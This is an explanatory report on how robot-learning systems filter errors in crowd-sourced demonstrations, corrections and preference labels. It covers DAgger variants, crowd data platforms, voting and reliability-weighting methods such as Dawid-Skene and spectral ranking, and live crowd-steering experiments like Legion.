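# Filtering noisy human feedback for learned robot policies

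## How crowd workers teach robot policies and where errors enter

In robotics, filtering noisy human feedback means screening the examples and corrections that people give a learning robot, so that fewer of their mistakes end up in its behavior. This became necessary as teaching spread beyond a few researchers who knew the machine well. The teachers may now be contractors steering a simulated arm with a phone, volunteers playing a game, or paid workers who have never stood in front of the robot. Much of what they contribute is good, but some of it is wrong, and the errors are not labeled.

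A robot policy is a rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes (camera images, joint positions) to what it does next. The most common way to learn a policy from people is behavior cloning. Someone performs the task, usually by steering the robot, and the system records a demonstration, a sequence of observations paired with the actions the person took. A supervised learning algorithm then adjusts the policy π to give those actions high probability, by minimizing the average of −log π(action | observation) over all the recordings. This formula has no term for the quality of an action, so a fumbled grasp counts as much as a clean one.

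### Compounding error, and why robots need corrections

Even when every demonstration is perfect, a policy trained by behavior cloning can fail because its own actions determine what it observes next. A single mistake can put the robot in a position that no demonstrator visited, leaving the policy with no example to copy.

Suppose a policy errs on 1% of steps in familiar states and, pessimistically, that every step after its first error also goes wrong. On average, about 2 steps go wrong in a 20-step task, 7 in a 40-step task and 37 in a 100-step task. If errors were independent, the averages would be 0.2, 0.4 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the general bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Over T steps, a policy with error rate ε on the demonstrator's states can accumulate up to T²ε more loss than the demonstrator,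 so doubling the task length quadruples the worst case.

Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), and most later work on corrections builds on it. A policy cloned from ordinary demonstrations attempts the task. The system records the states the policy reaches, including awkward ones, and an expert gives the right action for each. The system adds these pairs to the original data, retrains the policy on all of it, and repeats the process. The extra error then grows with the task length T rather than T², provided that one wrong action does only limited damage once the expert takes over again. If a single mistake is unrecoverable, this advantage can disappear. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that the bounds depend on assumptions about the learning algorithm and the loss it can achieve, and do not guarantee performance on a finite amount of data.

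The expert's answers in this loop are corrections, which are actions or rules that a person supplies because the policy did something wrong or was about to. Ross and colleagues could treat the expert as something to query at will, and in one of their test games the expert was a planning program. This works less well with people. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that someone who labels a car's steering without actually steering gets no feedback from the vehicle. If control instead switches back and forth between person and policy, the person feels a lag in the controls and starts to adapt to it. The labels get worse even though the driver is as skilled as before.

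In human-gated DAgger, the policy drives the car until a person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes sole control, steers back to safety, and returns control to the policy. Only the person's actions during these takeovers enter the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a road with stationary cars to weave between, starting every method from a policy cloned on 10,000 labels and then refining it over five rounds. On a real test car with simulated obstacles, the purely cloned policy left the road six times and collided once. The DAgger policy left the road once and collided once, and the human-gated policy did neither. They acknowledge that these counts are too small to be reliable. The simulation results are more telling. Ordinary DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, just as the half-trained policy was getting a larger share of the control. Kelly and colleagues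 suspect that lag had degraded the human labels.

In robot-gated methods, the robot decides when to ask for help. ThriftyDAgger does so in states that are novel, meaning that several copies of the policy disagree about what to do, or risky, meaning that the estimated chance of finishing the task is low. According to *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), human-gated methods need a person who is actively involved throughout, while robot-gated methods remove that burden but assume that the moments of high uncertainty are the moments to intervene. Robot gating suits crowd workers better, since they are unlikely to watch a stranger's robot all day.

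### Collecting from many people

*ROBOTURK* (Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) was an early demonstration that remote workers could supply full robot motions with a device they already owned. Workers watched a simulated arm in a web browser and moved an iPhone to control it. In 22 hours of system use, remote contractors made 3,224 attempts at two tasks, sorting objects into bins and fitting nuts onto pegs. The dataset kept the 2,218 successful attempts, totaling 137.5 hours of motion, and excluded the other 1,006. This is already a filter, though about the crudest available, since it checks only whether the worker completed the task.

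The same work gives a reason to be careful about discarding demonstrations, because having more of them can improve the policy. Mandlekar and colleagues used the demonstrations as starting points for reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and reward. On a simplified can-picking task, the average score was 385 out of a possible 1,000 with 100 demonstrations and 641 with 1,000, although results varied a great deal from run to run.

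*COBALT* (Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a more recent platform of the same kind, reached a wider crowd: more than 50 inexperienced operators in nine countries, who used smartphones to steer simulated robots over five days. The resulting dataset holds 7,510 demonstrations (50.6 hours), including 764 from a preliminary user study. Before training, the team kept only the half of the demonstrations in which the robot's hand traveled the least, reasoning that long, wandering paths are usually bad.

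RoboCade went after motivation instead. Mirchandani, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *RoboCade*, put real robot arms behind a web page with points, badges and a leaderboard, and gave players a low-cost controller that they move as if it were the robot's own arm. Eighteen novices took part in the user study, seven of them in a different US state from the robot. They completed 77.1% of tasks with the game interface and 69.7% with a plain one. For training, the team collected 200 demonstrations on each of three game tasks and mixed them with 80 to 150 conventional demonstrations of a related practical task. Success on the practical tasks rose by 16 to 56 percentage points. The lower end of that range includes a desk-tidying task that went from 12% to 28%, which in 25 trials means from three successes to seven, so luck could account for a fair part of it. The paper names quality control with novices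 as an open problem and suggests awarding points for good trajectories. (An earlier project from some of the same people, Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboCrowd*, had put a robot in a university café, where over 200 passers-by volunteered.)

By late 2026, these research projects looked small next to the commercial trade in robot data. 钛媒体's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”*, an October 2026 feature in the Chinese technology press about people who collect this data for a living, describes three methods: steering a real robot through a virtual-reality headset, doing chores with a handheld gripper that imitates a robot's hand, and filming one's own work from a first-person view. Filming, which needs no robot, has grown fastest.

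- The Chinese retailer JD announced in April 2026 that it would gather 10 million hours of such video within two years, using up to 600,000 people, according to 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*.
- The American robot maker Figure launched a paid collection app, Index, in August. By October it had taken in 37.5 million clips and reached 112 countries, 易 also reports.
- The startup Memories.ai says its contributors recorded more than 1 million hours in the first month of its beta, in the account of Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*.

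Companies also pay people in India to record their housework, according to *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026).

A first-person video contains no robot actions, so it is not quite a demonstration in the sense above. Developers still have to work out how to translate a human hand's movement to a machine with a different body. Screening matters here too, and it directly affects workers' pay. 易 writes that one Chinese platform pays a base rate of 20 yuan per valid hour and removes footage it judges invalid. Workers therefore earn nothing for valid footage that the platform rejects by mistake.

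### The kinds of error

Crowd workers' contributions can be wrong for largely unrelated reasons, so a single filter is unlikely to catch every error.

Some crowd workers misunderstand why the robot failed. For example, they may see that a robot has stopped in front of a shelf but not that the ingredient it was trained to fetch is missing, and therefore suggest a fix for a problem it does not have. Such an answer can be fluent and careful, so its form does not show that it is useless.

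In a slip of control, the person knows what to do but makes the wrong movement, such as closing the gripper early or overshooting with the arm and knocking the cup. Slips often leave marks in the recorded motion, such as jerks, detours and repeated tries. They also depend heavily on equipment and practice. In Agarwal and colleagues' 12-person user study, 29% of attempts with a smartphone ended in a reset, compared with 42% with a virtual-reality headset. People who had first taken a short training course reset significantly less often, which suggests that training can prevent some of the errors a filter would otherwise have to remove.

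Delay distorts the data even when operators do everything right. If the video reaches an operator late, the recorded action is a response to a scene that has already changed. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Mandlekar and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in completion times when they added 120 milliseconds of one-way delay for eight students. But users in California took 28 seconds longer on average to complete the bin-sorting task through a server in China than through one in Oregon. Both results concern whether and how fast people finish, not whether each recorded action suits the observation stored with it.

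Inattention does most of its damage in corrections. Human-gated methods rely on a person to notice trouble and take over, and Kelly and colleagues say theirs is unsuitable where the person cannot quickly spot danger and react. A late takeover records only the end of the recovery. Filtering cannot fix a missed takeover, because there is no correction in the data to filter.

Other corrections fit only the case shown. In the kitchen-robot study *Correct Me If I'm Wrong* (van Waveren, Pek and colleagues, 2022), one participant was asked for a general rule to keep a coffee-carrying robot off a carpet where it gets stuck, and told it to go one tile down, one right and one up. That may work in this kitchen, but if the carpet is moved or the room is larger, the same steps can lead the robot somewhere unintended.

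The last kind of error is deliberate junk from workers who want to be paid without doing the work. They paste text from the instructions as their answers, or submit footage in which people do almost nothing. This is the most obvious kind of error, though probably not the rarest when workers are paid.

A person may also do something right that other people did not do. A situation often has several valid actions, meaning actions that would safely advance the task. For example, a robot can lift a mug by the handle or the rim, or pass an obstacle on the left or the right. A method that filters contributions only by how common they are can fail to distinguish a rare valid action from a mistake. The buyer may even want rare contributions. The head of Memories.ai told Shao that two people making coffee in different kitchens can supply useful variation while doing the same task.

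### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter is any procedure that accepts, rejects or down-weights contributions before or during training. It can fail in two ways. A false accept is a wrong contribution let through, and a false reject is a right one thrown away. The kitchen-robot study supplies a convenient set of real counts, from 84 written corrections that the researchers had marked right or wrong by hand and then sorted automatically by similarity of wording:

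| | Sorted as right | Sorted as wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually right | 52 | 3 (false rejects) | 55 |
| Actually wrong | 11 (false accepts) | 18 | 29 |
| Total | 63 | 21 | 84 |

The sorting was correct for 70 of 84 answers, or 83%, compared with 65% if every answer had been accepted. It rejected only 5% of the right answers but accepted 38% of the wrong ones. A robot would receive the 63 accepted answers in the left-hand column, of which 11, or 17%, are wrong. Before sorting, 35% were wrong.

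Long recordings are harder to count this way because a demonstration may contain forty good seconds and one fumble. Whether it goes in the upper or lower row depends on the cutoff someone chooses.

Any filter should therefore be tested on how well it sorts contributions, which requires knowing independently which were right, and on how well a policy performs after training on what the filter kept. The second test measures the policy's success over repeated attempts, or rollouts, and compares it with that of a policy trained on the unfiltered pool. A filter can do well on one test and poorly on the other. Three false rejects are harmless if 52 similar answers remain, but harmful if those three were the only examples of an unusual situation. A false accept may have little effect among thousands of good demonstrations, or it may be the only data for a state where the policy most needs help.

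Published results often supply only part of this. Trained on the shorter-path demonstrations from COBALT, the strongest policies succeeded in all 50 rollouts of a lifting task, 94% of rollouts on a clean-up task and 12% on a kitchen task. Agarwal and colleagues take the generally high scores to confirm that their filtering works. But their main results compare learning algorithms on the filtered data and don't include a policy trained on everything the crowd sent in. The scores therefore show that the selected demonstrations were good enough to learn several tasks from, but not whether including the discarded ones would have hurt performance.

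## How agreement between people is turned into a filter

An agreement filter evaluates each contribution by how closely it matches what other people gave for the same situation. Its main appeal is that it works without knowing the correct action for each situation, which teams that ask a crowd usually don't know either.

Agreement is useful as a filter because there are usually many ways to get a robot task wrong and only a few to get it right, so two people are more likely to give the same answer when both are right than when both are wrong. If a situation allows ten actions, one of them right, people might pick the right one 60% of the time and otherwise choose at random among the other nine. Two people answering independently will then both be right 36% of the time and make the same mistake less than 2% of the time, so when they match, they are right about 95% of the time. With only two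 possible answers, the same two people make the same mistake 16% of the time, and a match is right only 69% of the time. Most of the mathematics below uses two answers because that is easiest to write down, but agreement is also the weakest evidence of a right answer in that case.

"Independently" means that, for a given right answer, one person's mistake doesn't make another person's mistake more likely. The voting and weighting methods below all rely on this assumption in some form. It fails when people all watch through the same badly placed camera.

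### Majority vote

Let n people, an odd number, each be right with probability p. The chance that one particular group of k people is right and everyone else is wrong is pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are C(n,k) such groups, so adding up every case in which more than half are right gives

P(majority right) = Σ C(n,k) pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n+1)/2 to n.

Suppose p = 65%, the share of right answers in the kitchen-robot study. With three people, all three are right 27.5% of the time and exactly two are right 44.4% of the time, so the majority is right about 72% of the time. With five people the majority is right 76% of the time, and with seven, 80%. Accuracy rises slowly after that, and reaching 95% takes nearly thirty people. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out this principle for juries in 1785. He also showed that adding people makes the majority less accurate when each person is right less than half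 the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right 43% of the time with three people and 39% with seven.

A vote picks one answer per question. A system turns the vote into a filter by accepting the answers that match the winning one and rejecting the rest. The error rates below are for people who are right 65% of the time and choose between two answers.

| Rule for accepting an answer | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
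|---|---|---|
| At least two of three people gave it | 12% | 58% |
| All three people gave it | 58% | 12% |
| At least four of seven people gave it | 12% | 35% |

The two-of-three rule rejects a right answer only if the other two people are both wrong, but it accepts a wrong answer if either of them makes the same mistake. Requiring all three to agree accepts fewer wrong answers but rejects more right ones. The accepted answers are then right 86% of the time, but only 32% of the questions yield any data.

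Majority vote is sometimes the best possible way to combine people's answers. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026) compared it with the most accurate guess available to someone who knows the contributors' error rates and how often each answer is true. They proved that majority vote matches this guess if and only if each answer is true more often than people err, assuming that the contributors are equally reliable, do better than chance, and make both kinds of mistake equally often. If people err 35% of the time, for example, each answer must be true for more than 35% of the questions.

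Many questions about robots are more lopsided than that. Suppose a policy's next action is safe 90% of the time and three people with 65% reliability all call it unsafe. It is still safe with a probability of 58%, so the best guess goes against a unanimous crowd. (A sensible system would stop the robot anyway, since a crash costs more than a pause. The theorem counts both mistakes equally.)

Purificato and colleagues found that majority vote was right 94.2% of the time on 500 real two-answer questions with an almost even split, the same as their approximation of the ideal. On another dataset, with a 78–22 split, majority vote was right 74.0% of the time and the approximation 78.4%.

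### Giving reliable people more weight

Majority vote also wastes information when some people are much better than others. If two answers are equally likely beforehand, a vote from someone with reliability p multiplies the odds on that answer by p/(1−p). Independent votes multiply together, so their logarithms add up, and each person's vote should carry the weight

w = log[p/(1−p)].

Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of log 9, or 2.20. Someone who is right 60% of the time gets log 1.5, or 0.41, and three such people together get 1.22. One person at 90% therefore outweighs three at 60% who all give the opposite answer, and in that case is right about 73% of the time. It takes six people at 60% to outvote one at 90%. A person at 50% has zero weight. Below 50% the weight is negative, which reverses the vote, so a vote from someone who is right 20% of the time is as useful as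 one from someone who is right 80% of the time.

A method called Advise applies the same log-odds weight directly to a policy. A trainer marks the robot's actions as right or wrong. If the trainer's reliability is C and an action has received Δ more "right" marks than "wrong" ones, its score is proportional to [C/(1−C)]^Δ, whose logarithm is Δ times the log-odds weight. The system multiplies the policy's own probability for that action by this score. Two net "right" marks from an 80% reliable trainer multiply the probability by 16 before rescaling.

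Advise assumes a single trainer whose reliability is known in advance. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez extended it to several trainers in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), estimating each one's reliability as feedback arrived. They also asked for feedback only on the actions the policy was most uncertain about. With simulated trainers, this sped up learning in most of their tasks, which were simple games and a simulated blood-sugar controller.

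### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The weights are useful only if the reliabilities are known. They can be estimated with test questions that have known answers, but that again requires an answer key. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses the same problem in patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true response may be unavailable.

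Their solution alternates between two estimates. Let q be the current probability that the true answer to a question is yes.

- **Scoring the people (the M-step).** A person's success rate on true yeses is the sum of q over the questions where they said yes, divided by the sum of q over all the questions they answered. The rate on true noes is the same calculation with 1−q in place of q and "no" in place of "yes".
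- **Scoring the answers (the E-step).** For each question, multiply together the probabilities of everyone's answers on the assumption that the truth is yes. Call the product A. Do the same on the assumption that the truth is no, and call it B. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the new q is A/(A+B). Otherwise, multiply A and B by how common each answer is first.

The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. One round is easy to do by hand if each person has a single reliability rather than two. Suppose five people watch six clips and say whether the gripper is holding the cup.

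| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Clip 4 | Clip 5 | Clip 6 | Matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | 5 of 6 |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | 5 of 6 |
| Cem | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | 3 of 6 |
| Dia | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 of 6 |
| Eva | no | no | no | no | yes | no | 4 of 6 |
| Majority | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | |

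Starting from the majority answers, the M-step gives Ana and Ben a reliability of 5/6, Cem and Dia 1/2, and Eva 2/3. A vote from Ana or Ben therefore multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 5, a vote from Eva multiplies them by 2, and a vote from Cem or Dia leaves them unchanged. In the E-step for clip 6, Ana and Ben's "yes" votes have a combined factor of 25, and the three "no" votes have a combined factor of 2. The odds of "yes" are 12.5 to 1, a probability of 93%, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes". The other five answers stay the same, with probabilities of 93% to 98%.

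The next M-step estimates each person's accuracy from these probabilities instead of the original majority. Ana and Ben rise to 95%, Eva drops to 53%, and Cem and Dia drop to 35% and 33%. Because Cem and Dia are now below 50%, their votes count as evidence for the opposite answer. Six clips are far too few to justify such confident estimates. The calculation also treats Ana and Ben's perfect match as evidence that both are accurate, which is reasonable only if Ben did not copy from Ana.

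The starting point also matters, because the steps can settle on a solution that is better than nearby solutions but not the best overall. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) starts from a majority vote, as above, but rounds each q to a definite answer before scoring people again. *SkillAggregation* (2024) describes a version that starts with random reliabilities between 50% and 100%. *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (2016) proves that a single round is optimal when the initial estimates are suitable.

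Results on real data vary accordingly. When Purificato and colleagues ran Dawid and Skene's method on a dataset in which 88% of the questions had the same true answer, it was right 94.0% of the time, against 90.5% for majority vote. Always giving the common answer would have scored 88%. On a balanced dataset, the method scored 50.2%, against 88.7% for majority vote. That score probably reflects a failed run rather than the method's real accuracy, because it is close to chance on questions where majority vote works well.

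### Ranking people by how their answers co-vary

A spectral method gets the reliabilities without guessing the answers first. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, code each answer as +1 or −1 and calculate the covariance of every pair of contributors, a measure of how much their answers move together. If their errors are independent, only the truth can make two people's answers co-vary. The covariance of persons i and j is then

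qᵢⱼ = (2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − b²),

where π is a person's accuracy averaged over the two true answers, and b is the difference between how often each answer is true.

For example, suppose three people are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time on evenly split questions. Their values of 2π − 1 are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, so the three covariances are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Someone who knows only these covariances, and none of the correct answers, can calculate how accurate the first person is. 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 is 0.64, and its square root is 0.8, which means the first person is right 90% of the time.

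With more people and a limited number of questions, the covariances never fit this pattern perfectly. The method therefore estimates the matrix's leading eigenvector, in effect the list of numbers whose pairwise products best fit the covariances. Reversing the sign of every number would fit equally well, so the method also relies on the assumption that most contributors are better than chance. In simulations with 100 contributors and 600 questions, Parisi and colleagues found that the contributor with the largest weight was actually the most accurate at least 80% of the time.

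The resulting weights are proportional to 2π − 1, which approximates the log-odds weight for people whose π is not far above 50%. The approximation gives experts too little weight. One person at 90% has a weight of 0.8 and is outvoted by five people at 60%, whose combined weight is 1.0. With log-odds weights, the expert would narrowly win, by 2.20 to 2.03. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be suboptimal when one contributor is far better than the rest.

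*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applies this to comparisons of robot behavior. People watch two short clips of a robot and choose the better one. Crowd-PrefRL uses spectral weights to combine everyone's choices into one label per pair. A reward model learns from these labels to score the preferred clips higher, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy to earn high scores.

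The tests used simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 users, 100 of each size, with users' error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. An earlier study of real people had found rates of 12% to 37%. For clips of a simulated walking robot, the spectral labels had fewer errors than majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points. They also had fewer errors than the best individual member in nearly all the crowds. The advantage over majority vote grew with the spread of error rates, as expected, because equal weights are appropriate when users are equally accurate.

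To test whether a small gain in label accuracy affects the learned policy, Chhan and colleagues chose a 15-user crowd in which the spectral labels were about 4 points more accurate than the majority labels. Policies trained on the spectral labels earned more reward in all three locomotion tasks, and in two they came close to policies trained on perfect labels. In a second crowd, where the spectral and majority labels were about equally accurate, the rewards were also closer. Each result averages six of ten runs, leaving out the two best and the two worst. This is decent evidence that better labels help, but it comes from one crowd of each kind.

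They also tested whether the weights could reveal a minority with a different goal. Eleven simulated users wanted a hopping robot to move forward, and four wanted it to jump high. With clips from early in training, the weights separated the two groups, with the dividing line at about zero. Later, the robot had learned to do both, so the groups stopped disagreeing about the clips and the weights no longer separated them. A low weight therefore reflects disagreement over the clips people saw, and may not reflect a lasting trait of the person.

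Crowd-PrefRL requires every user to label every pair, which is expensive with real people. An earlier method, from *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds* (Zhang and Kashima, 2021), does not require this. It estimates the reliability of each label from the identity of the person who gave it, the other labels for the same pair, and the reward model's current prediction. In the experiments, at most ten of the 2,500 simulated annotators labeled any one pair. On four Atari games, the method clearly beat majority vote on two and reached a similar final score faster on the other two. On one game, a version that used only the person's identity did slightly better than the full method.

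*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) does without repeated labels. People can label completely different pairs of clips, because the method compares everyone's choices with the same reward model rather than directly with one another. Each contributor k has a trust value αₖ, and the probability that k prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is σ(αₖ(R₁ − R₂)), where R is the reward model's score for a clip and σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model and the trust values together. A person's α is positive if their choices tend to match the scores, near zero if they are unrelated to the scores, and negative if they tend to be reversed.

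Hosseini and colleagues tested their method with four simulated contributors, of whom three were reliable and one consistently preferred the worse clip. On a simulated sweeping task, the resulting policy succeeded about 85% of the time, while a policy trained by treating all four alike stayed near zero. On a walking task, a Dawid–Skene-style reliability estimate in the same reward model leveled off at a score of about 850, compared with 950 for their own method. But their method still needs reliable people to outnumber those who give reversed answers. With one reliable contributor and three reversed ones, training settled on the reversed reward in all 200 runs.

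These methods all assume there is one underlying ranking of behavior. For crowds whose members judge by different criteria, *PrefMoE* (2026) instead learns several reward models and blends them according to the motion.

### Comparing answers that are not multiple choice

Voting works when two people can give exactly the same answer. But two people almost never write the same sentence, place a gripper in exactly the same position or steer a robot arm along exactly the same path, so the filter needs a measure of similarity and a cutoff below which two answers count as different.

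For text, the simplest measure is the number of words two answers share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. "Move the cup left" and "move the cup right" share three of five words and score 0.6, although a robot that follows the wrong one could knock over a glass. "Move the cup left" and "shift the mug leftwards" share one of seven and score 0.14, although they mean the same thing. Language models can do better by turning each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings are close together. This helps with synonyms but is less dependable with opposites, since people use "left" and "right" in much the same contexts. For robot instructions, it may be safer to convert each sentence into a command with an action, an object and a direction, and compare those parts separately.

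A pose consists of a position and an orientation, so the distance between two poses has to combine centimeters with degrees. A common form is

d = ‖x₁ − x₂‖ + λθ,

where x₁ and x₂ are the positions, θ is the angle of the single rotation that turns one orientation into the other, and λ sets how many centimeters a radian is worth. Take two grasps 2 cm apart, with the gripper turned by 90 degrees (1.57 radians). They are 3.6 cm apart if λ is 1 cm per radian and 17.7 cm apart if it is 10. Neither value is right in general. A quarter turn around a round jar makes no difference to the grasp, but around a mug it can put the fingers where the handle isn't.

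Once the distance between answers is defined, versions of majority vote and weighting also work for numerical answers. Suppose five people mark where to grasp a bar, at 30, 31, 31, 32 and 58 cm from its end. The median is 31 cm, while the average is 36.4 cm, a place nobody chose. For full poses, a system can choose the answer with the smallest total distance to all the others, which at least guarantees that a person proposed it. If people's errors are independent and have no consistent bias, the best average weights each person's answer by one divided by the variance of that person's errors. Someone whose typical error is 1 cm then counts nine times as much as someone whose typical error is 3 cm. Researchers have also extended the spectral method to numerical answers, according to *Active Semi-supervised Transfer Learning (ASTL) for Offline BCI Calibration* (2018), a paper on brain–computer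 interfaces.

Whole motions are harder to compare because people move at different speeds. If one person waits a second before reaching for the cup, comparing the recordings moment by moment makes two identical reaches look different throughout. Dynamic time warping avoids this by stretching the recordings to line up. It fills in a table in which each entry is the distance between point i of one motion and point j of the other, plus the smallest of the three neighboring entries that come before it. The last entry is the distance between the motions. For example, the distance between the positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 is zero because the pause adds no distance. Ignoring pauses works for a reach but is wrong for a task such as pouring, where timing matters. Another option is to compare people only within short time windows, as Legion, an early system for having several workers steer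 one robot together, did with their key presses.

The recordings also have to begin in comparable situations. Two good demonstrations with the cup in different places will differ for reasons unrelated to skill, so a system may need to measure positions relative to the cup rather than the table.

A clustering algorithm can then group the motions, for instance by repeatedly merging the two closest groups until the remaining groups are all farther apart than a cutoff. Suppose twelve people steer an arm around a box: seven go left, four go right and one hits it. Keeping only the largest group would discard four good demonstrations, whereas keeping every group with at least three members preserves both routes and rejects the collision. If the cutoff is too large, the left and right routes merge, and the collision may join them. If it is too small, minor differences in style put each recording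 in its own group, and the filter rejects all twelve.

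## Agreement filters tested with crowd workers and robots

Most experiments described so far used simulated contributors, whose mistakes are as independent as the programmer makes them. Tests with real crowd workers and a robot are much rarer. In the older ones, several people steered one robot live. Their agreement was used to choose the robot's action for the next second or two, and no policy was trained on the result. A 2022 study is closer to this report's subject because its workers wrote rules for changing a policy that a robot had already learned.

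### Steering one robot together

*Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces* (Lasecki, Murray and colleagues, 2011) introduced Legion, a system that gives several remote workers joint control of a program on someone's screen. Legion is now obsolete as a way to drive a robot, but later systems used its method of scoring workers.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, watched a live video of the program and sent back key presses. In the robot test, the program was the control page of a Rovio, a cheap webcam on wheels that drifts badly to the left when driven straight. The crowd had to steer it past some objects and into a tea kettle a few feet away. Each worker earned 5 cents if the crowd succeeded, plus up to 10 cents for speed and for agreeing with the others. Lasecki and colleagues tested five ways of merging the key presses, ten times each, and stopped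 any run that reached ten minutes.

| Method | Who controls the robot | Runs that reached the kettle | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | One worker for the whole run | 4 of 10 | 56 s |
| Mob | Everyone, with every key press sent on | 8 of 10 | 206 s |
| Vote | The most popular key in each window | 8 of 10 | 232 s |
| Active | A random worker, replaced after five idle windows | 10 of 10 | 166 s |
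| Leader | The worker who has agreed most with the crowd | 10 of 10 | 102 s |

(The time for solo covers only the successful runs. Three local students, driving alone, averaged 46 seconds.)

Legion divides time into one-second windows and compares the keys workers press in each to decide whether they agree. A much shorter window would separate key presses that mean the same thing, because workers react at different speeds. When they only had to type a letter that appeared on the screen, their delay averaged 0.85 seconds and varied widely.

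The vote method waits until the end of the window, then takes each worker's latest key and sends the robot the one with the most total weight. A worker's weight rises when others choose the same key. The wait makes the robot slow to respond, and voting can also alternate between two good plans. If some workers want to pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the winning key may switch between the two and drive the robot into the obstacle.

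The leader method lets one person carry out a plan. At the start of each window, Legion gives control to the worker with the highest weight, whose keys then go straight to the robot. To update the weights, it calculates what proportion of a worker's presses went to each key, as a vector a, and does the same for the whole crowd, as a vector c. The agreement score is the cosine of the angle between them:

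agreement = (a · c) / (‖a‖ ‖c‖)

new weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × agreement

Because α is less than 1, recent agreement counts for more than old agreement. Suppose 60% of the crowd's presses are forward, 30% right and 10% left. A worker who presses forward two-thirds of the time and right the rest scores 0.99, while one who only presses left scores 0.15. If α is 0.9 and both workers start with a weight of 0.5, their weights after ten seconds at these scores are 0.82 and 0.27.

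This score is inflated when there are few workers, because the crowd's vector includes the worker's own presses. On average, only 3.1 workers pressed a key in any one window. If three workers each press a different key, each scores 0.58 even though none of them agree.

Most solo runs failed because the worker disconnected before finishing, and replacing idle workers was enough to fix that. Active reached the kettle every time even though it picks its workers at random, so the success counts give no evidence that agreement helps. The evidence comes from the times. Leader was 64 seconds faster than active on average, which Lasecki and colleagues report as a significant difference. But the times varied widely, with standard deviations of 81 and 166 seconds, and their test has the degrees of freedom of a paired comparison although nothing obvious pairs the runs. If the two sets of runs are independent,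 the t-statistic is about 1.1, which is far from significant. Leader may well be better, but ten runs are too few to tell.

Workers found it harder to agree when they had more keys to choose from. In a second test, the crowd had to copy a handwritten table into a spreadsheet and could use any key or mouse click. Vote failed in all ten runs, while active and leader each succeeded in nine.

Two years later, in *Crowdsourcing for Deployable Intelligent Systems*, Lasecki (2013) still considered leader election the most effective method, although each leader typically stayed in charge for less than a second. Nobody can steer around an obstacle in that time, so the steady driving must have come from successive leaders who wanted much the same thing, or from one person being elected repeatedly.

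The leader method did less well with a faster machine. In *Real-time Opinion Aggregation Methods for Crowd Robotics*, Salisbury, Stein and Ramchurn (2015) hired 480 Mechanical Turk workers to fly a simulated drone with the four arrow keys. Between 4 and 13 workers were active in each run. They flew either a figure of eight marked by rings or a corridor where walls suddenly appeared in front of the drone. Salisbury and colleagues compared Legion's mob and leader methods with two of their own.

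Their Real-Time Majority method takes a new weighted vote immediately after every key press, counting each worker's latest key from the past two seconds. Real-Time Borda turns each press into two rankings, one for moving and one for turning. A forward press gives 3 points to forward, 2 to staying put and 1 to backward in the moving ranking, and 2 points to not turning and 1 to each direction in the turning ranking. The drone then combines the two winners, so it can fly forward and turn left at the same time, which no single arrow key can make it do.

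The published point values would rarely produce that combination, though. Forward outscores staying put only if more than half of the recent presses are forward, and left outscores not turning only if more than half are left. Both can be chosen only when the presses are split evenly between forward and left. Because the drone spent much less time stationary with this method, the software presumably broke ties in favor of moving or used different values.

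Real-Time Borda was the fastest method on the figure of eight, taking 1.8 seconds less per ring than the leader method, and it reacted to a new wall in 1.2 seconds. Real-Time Majority kept 10 cm closer to the ideal path than the leader method did. The leader method left the drone without a command for 12.5 seconds of every minute, because only one person's key presses counted and that person was often slow. Salisbury and colleagues conclude that the leader method is often unsuitable for controlling a drone in real time.

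Yet mob, which has no filter, kept closest to the ideal path. Workers got paid for voting whether or not their votes were useful, and they still steered well enough to correct one another's errors within moments. Salisbury and colleagues reject mob because one malicious worker could take over by pressing keys quickly. That worry is reasonable, but they left tests with malicious workers for future work.

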